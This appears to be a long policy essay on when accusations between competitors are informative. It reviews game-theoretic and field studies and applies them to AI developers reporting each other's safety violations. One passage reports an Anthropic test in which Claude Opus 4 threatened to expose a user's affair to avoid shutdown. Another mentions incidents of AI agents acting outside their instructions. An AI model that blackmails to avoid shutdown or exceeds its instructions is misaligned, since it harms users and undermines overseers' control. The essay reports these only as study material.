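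Some American universities have tried to remove the temptation to wait by using Callisto, a system that holds a student's allegation in confidence until a second student names the same person. Eight universities had adopted it by 2017. Lee and Suen argue that two allegations from such a system are less credible than two made openly, because a sealed allegation cannot encourage anyone else to report. In an article by the American Economic Association, Lee says that sealing removes the incentive to wait and see, but "you also kill the good incentive to encourage others". If the authority demands strong evidence, requiring every report to go through the system could make victims less willing to come forward.

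### When the offender anticipates the rule

In Lee and Suen's basic model, the guilty person does not respond to the rule requiring two accusers, although a calculating offender would. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, study someone who can commit up to two offences, each in front of a different witness. The witnesses decide separately whether to accuse. They want offences punished, but they face retaliation or stigma if they accuse and the authority does not convict, and each may hold a private grudge or sympathy.

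It seems sensible for the authority to add the accusations together. A defendant who is 80% likely to have committed each of two independent offences is 96% likely to have committed at least one. An authority that requires 90% certainty to convict would still acquit him on both charges if it judged them separately.

Pei and Strulovici show that this reasoning fails once people respond to it. Suppose the punishment is severe and the authority convicts when it is sure enough that the defendant committed at least one offence. If one accusation could bring a conviction, two would make it certain, and the punishment would deter all offences. But any accusation would then be false, so nobody should believe it. In equilibrium, the authority convicts only when both witnesses accuse, and the defendant responds by committing at most one offence.

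This reverses the witnesses' expectations, giving a false accuser more reason than an honest one to expect support. For example, of 100 potential offenders, 25 might commit only the first offence, 25 only the second and 50 neither. A witness who saw the first offence knows that the other witness saw nothing, and so expects to accuse alone and face retaliation. If that witness saw nothing, the case is one of the other 75, and in 25 of those the other witness saw an offence. A false accuser therefore has a one in three chance that a real witness will back the accusation.

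With two witnesses, accusations carry almost no information when the punishment is very severe, and the probability of an offence approaches the standard of proof. An authority that requires 90% certainty would then face offences in close to 90% of cases. With a single witness, severe punishment instead makes the accusation highly informative and offences rare. With more than two witnesses, the combined accusations become less informative as the number of witnesses grows.

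This is a reason for caution about Berentsen and colleagues' suggestion to test a winner only if two losers accuse. The same problem would arise with a company that knows a regulator acts only on two complaints, since it could cheat only one rival at a time. If companies cheat habitually, Lee and Suen's model fits better, and an honest accuser can expect others to come forward too. An authority that does not know which kind of offender it faces cannot tell whether requiring two accusers will make accusations more or less credible.

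Pei and Strulovici's first remedy is to judge each charge separately. An accusation about one offence then doesn't affect the verdict on the other, and the offender has no reason to ration his offences. The support a witness expects also no longer depends on what the witness saw. When punishment is severe, accusations become highly informative and offences become rare.

Following this rule takes discipline. Pei and Strulovici imagine a defendant who is 99% likely to have harmed one of two people, with a probability of 49.5% for each. A court that requires more than 50% for a specific charge acquits him but convicts another defendant who is 51% likely to be guilty of a single offence. A company or political party would find it hard to keep the first person and expel the second.

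The alternative is a milder punishment. If it falls within a certain range, a single accusation can lead to a conviction, and potential offenders commit either both offences or neither. Witnesses to an offence can again expect support, so their accusations are more informative and fewer people offend. But those who do offend commit more offences each, so the milder punishment may be a poor choice if each offence does serious harm.

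### Investigations that do not reveal the report

All of these rules assume that the accuser is willing to risk retaliation. A confidential reporting channel reduces that risk only if the accused cannot work out from the authority's actions that somebody has reported them. In the doping game, the controller tests every accused winner and nobody else. Each winner has beaten just one loser, so a winner who is tested knows that this loser made the accusation.

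Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study a wrongdoer who can threaten the only witness with retaliation if the authority intervenes. They find that an authority that responds too strongly to reports will stop receiving them. To keep the witness reporting, it must make its response depend less closely on the report.

For example, suppose an investigation would reduce a cheat's payoff by 10, and carrying out a threat harsh enough to silence the witness would reduce it by another 5. If the authority investigates 60% of reports and never investigates without one, the cheat makes the threat, the witness keeps quiet and no investigation follows. The cheat never has to carry out the threat, so making it doesn't reduce the payoff.

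Now suppose the authority also investigates 45% of the time when nobody has reported. The cheat can't tell why an investigation has begun, so if it threatens to retaliate after every investigation, it will have to retaliate even against a witness who stayed silent. On average, the cheat loses 6.75 (45% of 15) if it silences the witness and 6 (60% of 10) if it lets the witness speak. It therefore does better without the threat, and the authority hears from the witness.

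In this example, the authority must investigate without a report at least two-thirds as often as it does with one. The extra investigations are expensive, and many of them target innocent competitors. The minimum ratio falls when retaliation costs the cheat more. If carrying out the threat costs 20 instead of 5, the authority can investigate 60% of the time after a report and only 20% of the time without one. Penalties for retaliation therefore also let the authority respond more strongly to reports.

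The number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of misconduct under such threats, since a fall might mean either less cheating or fewer witnesses willing to talk. Chassang and Padró i Miquel nevertheless find that an authority can learn from unverifiable reports whether a policy works, as long as it designs the policy to make this possible. In the example, doubling both rates of investigation, from 20% and 30% to 40% and 60%, doubles what the cheat stands to lose whether he silences the witness or lets the witness speak. The cheat's reason to threaten is unchanged, so a fall in reports would suggest less cheating.

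### Deniability in practice

Chassang later helped to test a related method at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed its workers by telephone. For some workers, the system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. A supervisor who learned of a complaint in a worker's record therefore could not be sure that the worker had made it.

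The researchers can still estimate how many workers complained, because they know how often the system adds a complaint. If it turns 20% of answers into complaints at random and 24.7% of all records show one, then about 5.9% of the workers complained. Compared with direct questions, the method raised reports of physical harassment by 290%, from 1.5%, sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%, and threatening behaviour by 45%, from 9.9%. The sample was 2,245 workers, who answered questions about their direct supervisors, according to the researchers' summary on VoxDev.

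This is good evidence that fear of exposure keeps people quiet, but weaker evidence about rivals, because the workers were not competing with their supervisors for a prize. Deniability also protects false accusers, and a rise in reports does not by itself show that all the new ones were true. The workers probably had less reason than a competitor to invent a complaint.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, quantify how much an authority's behaviour may reveal. In their model, an auditor receives confidential reports about several organisations and repeatedly chooses one to audit, and the organisations see every choice. They assume the worst case, in which an organisation trying to find out whether a particular report exists already knows the auditor's method and every other report.

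Their guarantee uses differential privacy, a standard from computer science that limits how far one person's data can change what outsiders see. Adding or removing a single report may change the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ, so the organisation's chance of guessing correctly whether someone filed the report rises by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.1 and the organisation would otherwise have a 50% chance of guessing correctly, watching the audits can raise that chance to at most 55%.

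The simplest way to provide this is to ignore the reports some of the time and pick an organisation at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this method makes the audits nearly useless. With ten organisations and δ at 0.1, an auditor using it picks the most-reported organisation at most 20% of the time, even if there are hundreds of reports against that organisation. A purely random auditor would pick it 10% of the time.

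Under one proposed rule, the auditor adds random noise to the number of reports about each organisation and audits the one with the highest noisy total. That organisation's count then resets to zero. A large lead can outweigh the noise. For a single choice between two organisations, with δ at 0.1, the formula implies that the auditor picks the one with more reports 57% of the time if it leads by one report, 81% if it leads by five and 96% if it leads by ten. A longer series of audits requires more noise, but the amount needed grows slowly.

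The main difficulty with reports from rivals is that there may be too few of them. Strong deniability works best with many reporters, such as the employees of a large company. An industry with three competitors may produce only one report about a violation, and a lead of one barely affects the auditor's choice. Loosening the guarantee to a δ of 0.5 would raise the 57% to 83%, but it would let the accused improve its guess by as much as 25 percentage points.

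The guarantee weakens if the same person reports repeatedly, since five reports can reveal up to five times as much as one. Richter and Kusner also assume that the auditor is trustworthy, and they tested the method only in simulations. The guarantee covers only the choice of whom to audit. If investigators arrive and immediately ask for a contract that only one rival had seen, the company will know who reported it. A public fine for a false accusation would also identify the accuser, so an authority that wants to preserve deniability while fining accusers whose reports are refuted has to collect the fines in private.

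### Keeping the report away from the reporter's prize

The remaining approach is to ask rivals only about matters that cannot affect their own chances. Economists have studied this most closely for groups that choose a winner from among their own members. Under ordinary voting, a member can sometimes improve her own chances by not nominating the person she thinks deserves to win. Suppose Ann and Ben each have three nominations from their colleagues, nobody else has any, and Ann thinks Ben deserves the prize. If she nominates him, he wins. If she nominates someone with no chance, she and Ben tie.

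In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (2013), Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin call a rule impartial if nobody's message can affect whether that person wins. One simple impartial rule is to split the group in half at random and have the first half choose a winner from the second. Only people who can't win have a vote, so nobody who cares only about winning has a reason to lie.

However, the best candidate has a 50% chance of being in the first half and so being unable to win. Holzman and Moulin construct rules that share influence and opportunity more evenly, but they also prove that no impartial rule can guarantee both that a candidate nominated by all the others will win and that a candidate nominated by nobody will lose.

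The equivalent for accusations would be to ask competitors in one league about competitors in another, where the two leagues have separate prizes. Removing a cheat from the other league brings the accuser nothing, so B falls to zero. With R at 2, F at 6 and c at 1, the accusation threshold then rises from 50% to 87.5%, which is too high if the authority wants to hear about well-founded suspicions. Because the accuser has less to gain, the authority no longer needs such a heavy penalty, and reducing F to zero brings the threshold back to 50%.

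But competitors in another league usually know less, because the knowledge that makes a rival a useful witness often comes from competing for the same prize. They may not see the bids, test results or training camps of the people they are asked about. They are also impartial only if they care about nothing but their own success. An athlete may want a friend in the other league to win, and two companies in separate markets could agree to protect each other. Even without such ties, a person whose answer can't affect their own prize has no reason to lie, but also no particular reason to answer carefully.

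Reshmaan Hussam, Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth tested how serious these problems are in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2022). In Amravati, India, they asked small groups of neighbours who owned very small businesses to rank one another by how much each would gain from extra capital. The researchers then gave grants of about $100 to a third of the 1,345 entrepreneurs. They chose the recipients at random so that they could measure the grants' effects and compare them with the rankings.

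The entrepreneurs knew a great deal about each other. The grants earned an average return of 9.4% per month, but the estimated return was between 24% and 30% among entrepreneurs whom their peers ranked in the top third. A lender with no other information could have roughly tripled its return on capital by using the peer rankings.

People who knew the answer did not always give it honestly. The researchers told some participants that the rankings would influence who received grants, and told others they would not. Rankings were less accurate when they could affect the grants, because participants favoured family members and close friends. The impartial rules would not have prevented this, because they remove only a person's interest in their own prize.

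Hussam, Rigol and Roth found that payments for accuracy made the rankings more truthful. The returns on the grants would not be known for months, so the payments depended on how each person's answers compared with those of others in the group. Cross-reporting, an idea from economic theory, also improved accuracy. The organiser asks several people about the same matter so that one person's answers can expose another's bias.

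Both methods need several people who know the same facts and have not agreed on a story. If a group coordinated on one false ranking, its members could confirm each other's reports and collect the payment. The experiment also asked people to recommend their neighbours for a grant, and a neighbour who was ranked low lost only a chance of $100. Much more is at stake when competitors report violations, and an authority may never learn the truth it would need to check their reports.

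## Which conditions would make reports between AI developers informative

AI developers have promised to take safety measures, and some of their leaders say they would slow down if their competitors did too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange to introduce a model in which each developer wants to stop only if its rival stops. Developers could make such promises more safely if they had reliable reports of who was breaking them.

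Economists have modelled races between AI developers, but the models described here leave out false reports. Most conclusions below about developers' accusations are therefore inferences from other contests.

### Models of races between AI developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to modelling reports between rivals. Two developers race for a prize much larger than anything they earn along the way. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them raises its speed from 1 to s but creates a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

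Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if p exceeds 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one, so precautions become the norm only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between the two thresholds, developers would be better off if they both took precautions, but carelessness spreads because developers copy whatever has worked for others.

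Han and colleagues then let a careful developer slow down a careless one, though this also slows the careful developer. They suggest reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media as one way to do this. Such sanctions can reduce carelessness when the risk is between the two limits, even if they slow both developers equally. When the risk is below 33%, highly effective sanctions can also discourage risks that are worth taking.

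Han and colleagues assume that developers can see each other's carelessness and that only careful developers impose sanctions. They acknowledge that a developer might slow a competitor down for nefarious reasons, but leave this out of their model.

False reports can leave a careful developer worse off than if nobody could report anyone. Suppose a careful developer moves at a speed of 1 and a careless one at 1.5, and a report lowers the target's speed by 0.5 and has no downside for the reporter. If only the careful developer reports, both move at a speed of 1. If the careless developer also makes a false report, the careful one slows to 0.5, and the careless one is then twice as fast, compared with 1.5 times as fast without any reports.

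Two related papers treat detection differently. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers face a fixed chance of discovery in each round, and no rival has to report them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues let developers choose whether to promise precautions. The promise binds only if both developers make it, and only a developer that breaks it faces a sanction. They find that this works well at every level of risk in a short race, so an authority deciding whom to punish would need to know who had broken a promise but not how dangerous the technology is.

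Accurate reports could help most when developers can hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can slow down to let safety research catch up. If the risk of disaster is high enough, they can sustain a slower pace without government enforcement, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. This becomes harder if each firm can conceal a new model until release, since a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Suppose both have agreed to develop at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed. If the other notices after six months, the cheating firm has gained three months of full-speed progress. An accurate report after two months would limit the gain to one month.

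In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that developers race until disaster strikes if they have too little trust that a rival would ever stop. A false accusation could reduce that trust. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a developer that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait and stop second.

Even a true report could make development less safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simple AI race with human players and found that falling behind led them to develop less safely. A developer that learns its rival has cut corners to get ahead may therefore cut corners too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same game, in which a careless round brings 1.5 steps of progress instead of 1, with language models as players. Players choose only how to develop, so neither study tests what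 happens when they can accuse each other.

### What a rival can observe

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves. A rival can add to this information by testing released models, monitoring traffic on its own service, studying incidents and hiring a competitor's staff.

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, so a rival's results can be easy to check. But testers can't tell from the model which safety tests its developer ran or whether the developer is using a more capable model internally. A rival can also keep trying until it gets an alarming result. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair if he shut it down. The researchers were trying to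 produce blackmail and made repeated attempts. They defend this as a way to learn what a model can do under specific circumstances, but the UK's AI Security Institute has criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

Suppose a rival tries 100 scenarios, and a sound model has a 3% chance of misbehaving in each. The rival then has a 95% chance of finding at least one alarming transcript to publish. The transcript would be almost no evidence that the model was unusually dangerous, because the rival could have found one for nearly any model. To make the result informative, the rival would have to choose its scenarios in advance and publish all the results.

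A developer can detect copying or other misuse by a competitor from traffic on its own service, but it can't tell from that traffic whether the competitor skipped a safety test. Incidents that harm outsiders may expose poor safety practices, but a rival often knows no more about these incidents than the victims or the public do.

New hires from a rival may know much more about it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The sample consists of well-known cases, so it may not represent whistleblowers in general. One of the few outsiders was Harry Markopolos, who worked for a competing investment firm when he concluded that Bernard Madoff's returns were impossible.

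Basing a report on what new hires know about a competitor is risky. They may have signed confidentiality agreements, and the developer that hired them may not want to admit that it has a competitor's secrets. The developer could instead encourage them to go directly to an authority, which would also keep its own interest out of the report.

### Why losing the race proves little

In the basic doping game, an athlete who cheats and loses knows that the winner also cheated. A developer that cut corners and still fell behind can't draw this conclusion, because its competitor may have hired better researchers, bought more computing power or had a better idea.

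Suppose cutting corners raises a developer's chance of beating an equally capable, careful rival from 50% to only 55%, and 30% of developers cut corners. By the formula for imperfectly effective doping, a loser who cut corners should estimate a 32.3% chance that the winner did too, compared with 32.0% for a careful loser. The careless loser knows almost nothing more about the winner than the careful one does, so offering it amnesty for its own misconduct would produce little information about the winner's conduct.

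Amnesties could still encourage informative reports from developers that took part in a shared scheme or saw direct evidence of a violation, because they would know about the misconduct instead of guessing from who won.

### What a developer gains by accusing

There are few leading developers and the prize is very large, so each could benefit substantially from a competitor's trouble. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentives behind racing into three parts: discounting of the future, the danger each developer creates for others, and the contest itself. The contest gives a developer a reason to slow its rivals down as well as to speed up.

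Conditional pledges could increase the benefit of accusing a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, "some citing competitor-contingent conditions". A developer whose obligations depend on what its competitors do can gain by persuading others that a competitor has gone ahead, though an accusation alone may not be enough to release it from its pledge.

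Suppose B is 3, R is 2, F is 6 and c is 1, which puts the accusation threshold at 50%. If the accusation also gives the developer an excuse to abandon a burdensome pledge, B might rise to 8. B would then exceed the sum of F and c, which is 7, so the threshold would fall below zero and the developer would accuse its competitor whatever it believes.

The result changes if the pledge lapses only after an independent investigator confirms the violation. The extra 5 then counts toward R, which rises to 7, while B stays at 3. The threshold is now 4/13, or about 31%, so a rival in the running example would still accuse only when it had seen suspicious signs. Rewording the pledge could therefore be enough to make accusations informative.

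More competitors may not reduce this motive. All of a leader's challengers share the benefit when it loses its lead, but each developer gets the full benefit of escaping its own pledge. If one accusation releases every developer, though, each may wait for another to take on the burden of making it.

Accusations are also uninformative if no authority can confirm or refute them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a developer may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. If no authority can settle an accusation, R and F are both close to zero, so a developer gains from accusing a rival whenever B exceeds c, whether or not it believes the accusation. Damage to the accuser's reputation might provide some refutation penalty, but only if people eventually learn that the accusation was false.

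Public complaints on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, show that accusations may carry little information when accusers risk nothing by making them. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than a million discussions there and found 15 that alleged violations of the European Union's AI Act. One user started ten of the 15, and other users reported that user as spam in three of those ten. The accusers were not necessarily competitors, and some of their complaints may have been correct. But an outsider who counted the complaints would have learned more about how often that user complained than about whether the models broke the law.

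### What keeps developers silent

A developer may also keep quiet about a rival's violation because it has failures of its own. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes incidents, made public since late August, in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Several developers disclosed incidents in 2026. A developer that accuses a competitor of losing control of its agents invites questions about its own agents. Judging by the repeated game, silence probably lasts longest between rivals with similar amounts to hide.

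Public disclosure can also reduce this silence. Once a developer has admitted an incident, a competitor can no longer threaten to reveal it. Requiring all developers to disclose serious incidents might therefore make them more willing to report each other, because each would have fewer secrets to protect. The effect would be smaller if developers disclosed only incidents that outsiders were about to discover anyway.

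Competition law may also discourage cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines whether American antitrust law could treat some safety agreements as restrictions on output or as improper exchanges of sensitive information. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may deter developers from working together, even if their fears are not well founded. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

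Employees who report violations risk personal retaliation. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, and four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. A developer that relies on new hires for information therefore depends on people who may suffer serious harm for providing it.

Developers that cooperate can retaliate against each other more easily than distant competitors can, so a lack of accusations among them is weak evidence that they all keep their promises.

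### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using its Claude models to improve their own through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

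Anthropic had unusually direct evidence because the alleged misconduct took place on its own service. It attributed the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by industry partners. It traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

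Anthropic also had something to gain from the accusation. It supports export controls on advanced chips, and it argued that the Chinese companies' rapid progress was not evidence that the controls had failed. It said this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If policymakers tightened the controls in response, Anthropic would benefit whether or not anyone had confirmed its account.

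The logs are good evidence for one part of the accusation, that someone used many accounts in a coordinated way. Linking the accounts to particular companies takes more interpretation, especially since one proxy network mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The logs alone cannot show how much the resulting data improved the companies' models. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of the exchanges, about 1% of the total, which is weak evidence for a claim about its overall progress.

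A similar accusation from OpenAI makes Anthropic's somewhat more credible. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. OpenAI could observe its own service, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's logs. But the two accusations are not fully independent, because both companies compete with the same Chinese developers and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers.

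Critics can also accept the facts but dispute that they amount to wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between theft and standard industry practice is unclear. Anthropic itself describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, which developers routinely apply to their own models. Anthropic complained about unauthorised access and competitors copying its capabilities, so an investigator would have to judge the accused companies' conduct against Anthropic's terms of service rather than a safety promise those companies had made.

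The case suggests that a self-interested developer can provide useful evidence when the misconduct harms it directly, as some selfish AI agents did in the simulated fishing competition. Anthropic published summaries of the logs, and an independent investigator with access to the logs themselves could check far more than a reader of the announcement can. Anthropic's argument about export controls needs to be assessed separately, because it could be wrong even if the logs are accurate.

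### Tests that both companies agreed to

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models. Felstead cites this pilot as an example of cross-testing, which he thinks could reveal dangerous behaviour that a developer's own tests miss.

Consent made the results easier to check, because the company whose model was being tested could repeat a test and dispute an unfair result. Each company also knew that the other was preparing a report, so exaggerating might have led the other to do the same.

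Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. Readers have more reason to trust a company's criticism of a competitor when the company also publishes the competitor's good results.

Mutual testing could also make both companies too lenient. If each fears a harsh report in return, both may choose easy tests or leave out embarrassing results. An independent evaluator could reduce this risk by choosing the tests and publishing all the results. Even then, the tests would cover only how released models behave, so they couldn't establish whether either company had kept its promises about internal security or the pace of development.

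A developer with something to hide can also refuse to take part. If cross-testing became routine, a refusal would be informative, much as a regulator can learn from a company's refusal to show its safety results. But after a single pilot, a developer could have many innocent reasons to decline, including cost and protecting trade secrets.

### Who could check an accusation

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry organisation whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about AI risks. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from attackers and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

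This exchange could help a developer check whether others have seen the same attack, but it is less suitable for accusations between members. The agreement lets recipients use shared information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards and evaluating models. Enforcing another member's promises is not one of them. The Forum also warns that members will share less if they fear penalties or competitive harm. Using the exchange to punish members could therefore destroy the cooperation it depends on.

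The Forum says its first year led to concrete safety improvements. Felstead notes that this claim is difficult to assess because few details of how members share information are public. Sharing also began only among the Forum's members, so it could not draw on what xAI or the Chinese developers knew.

Two rivals could instead appoint the same auditor and give it access to both companies. A developer could then report its suspicions privately to the auditor, which could investigate without revealing the competitor's secrets. This would reduce B, because the accuser would get no publicity before the auditor reached a conclusion. With only two companies, the auditor would also need to inspect regularly to hide who had complained. Neither company should be able to dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

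Trade secrets are a serious obstacle to mutual auditing. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from outside evaluators, partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. A mutual auditor would face the same problem because it would necessarily have ties to a competitor.

Outside evaluators are a partial alternative to reports between developers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access similar to what Anthropic's internal risk teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and company practices without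 Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them.

If a competitor accused Anthropic of breaking a safety promise, these evaluators might be able to check the claim from the inside. They are much better placed than outsiders who can only test Claude. CNA also reports doubts about their independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its permission to publish.

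Six people may also miss a lot. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. This could discourage rivals from reporting violations. Suppose a rival developer is certain of a violation, R is 2 and c is 1, and it gains nothing from the accusation itself. Even without a penalty for unproven claims, it needs at least a 50% chance of confirmation to report, so it stays silent if the evaluators are likely to miss the evidence.

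METR's access also covers only Anthropic, so METR cannot use it to confirm Anthropic's accusations against a competitor. If each company had its own evaluator, the evaluators could not easily compare their findings. Clubic reports that Anthropic even keeps its work from other METR researchers who work with the company on different projects.

### The conditions, from best met to least met

A report can be informative without meeting every condition. Trevor Graham's syringe, for example, was strong evidence whatever his motive. The order of the conditions below is a judgement about the situation in late 2026.

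1. The accuser has direct evidence that others can check. Developers can often meet this condition when a competitor misuses their service or releases a model with dangerous behaviour. They can rarely meet it for promises about internal work.

2. An independent investigator can examine the accused developer. Anthropic has made a substantial start with METR, but a small team that the company chose itself is not yet a general system for settling accusations. Evaluators would need comparable access to other developers, and enough staff to investigate specific claims.

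3. A developer can report a competitor without much risk to itself. The Forum provides a trusted way to share technical threats, but not complaints about members. Unclear antitrust rules and the fear of retaliation remain obstacles, particularly when the evidence comes from a former employee of the accused.

4. Promises are precise enough for an investigator to tell when a developer has broken one. The Future of Life Institute finds that safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority. Developers' calls for a conditional slowdown also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Without those details, two honest investigators could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

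5. The accuser benefits mainly if an investigation confirms the report. Competitive gains and conditional pledges both work against this. Developers could improve their pledges by stating that a competitor's violation releases them only after an independent finding.

6. A false accusation costs the accuser more than it gains. This is probably the least developed condition, because developers have no shared procedure for refuting accusations about safety promises.
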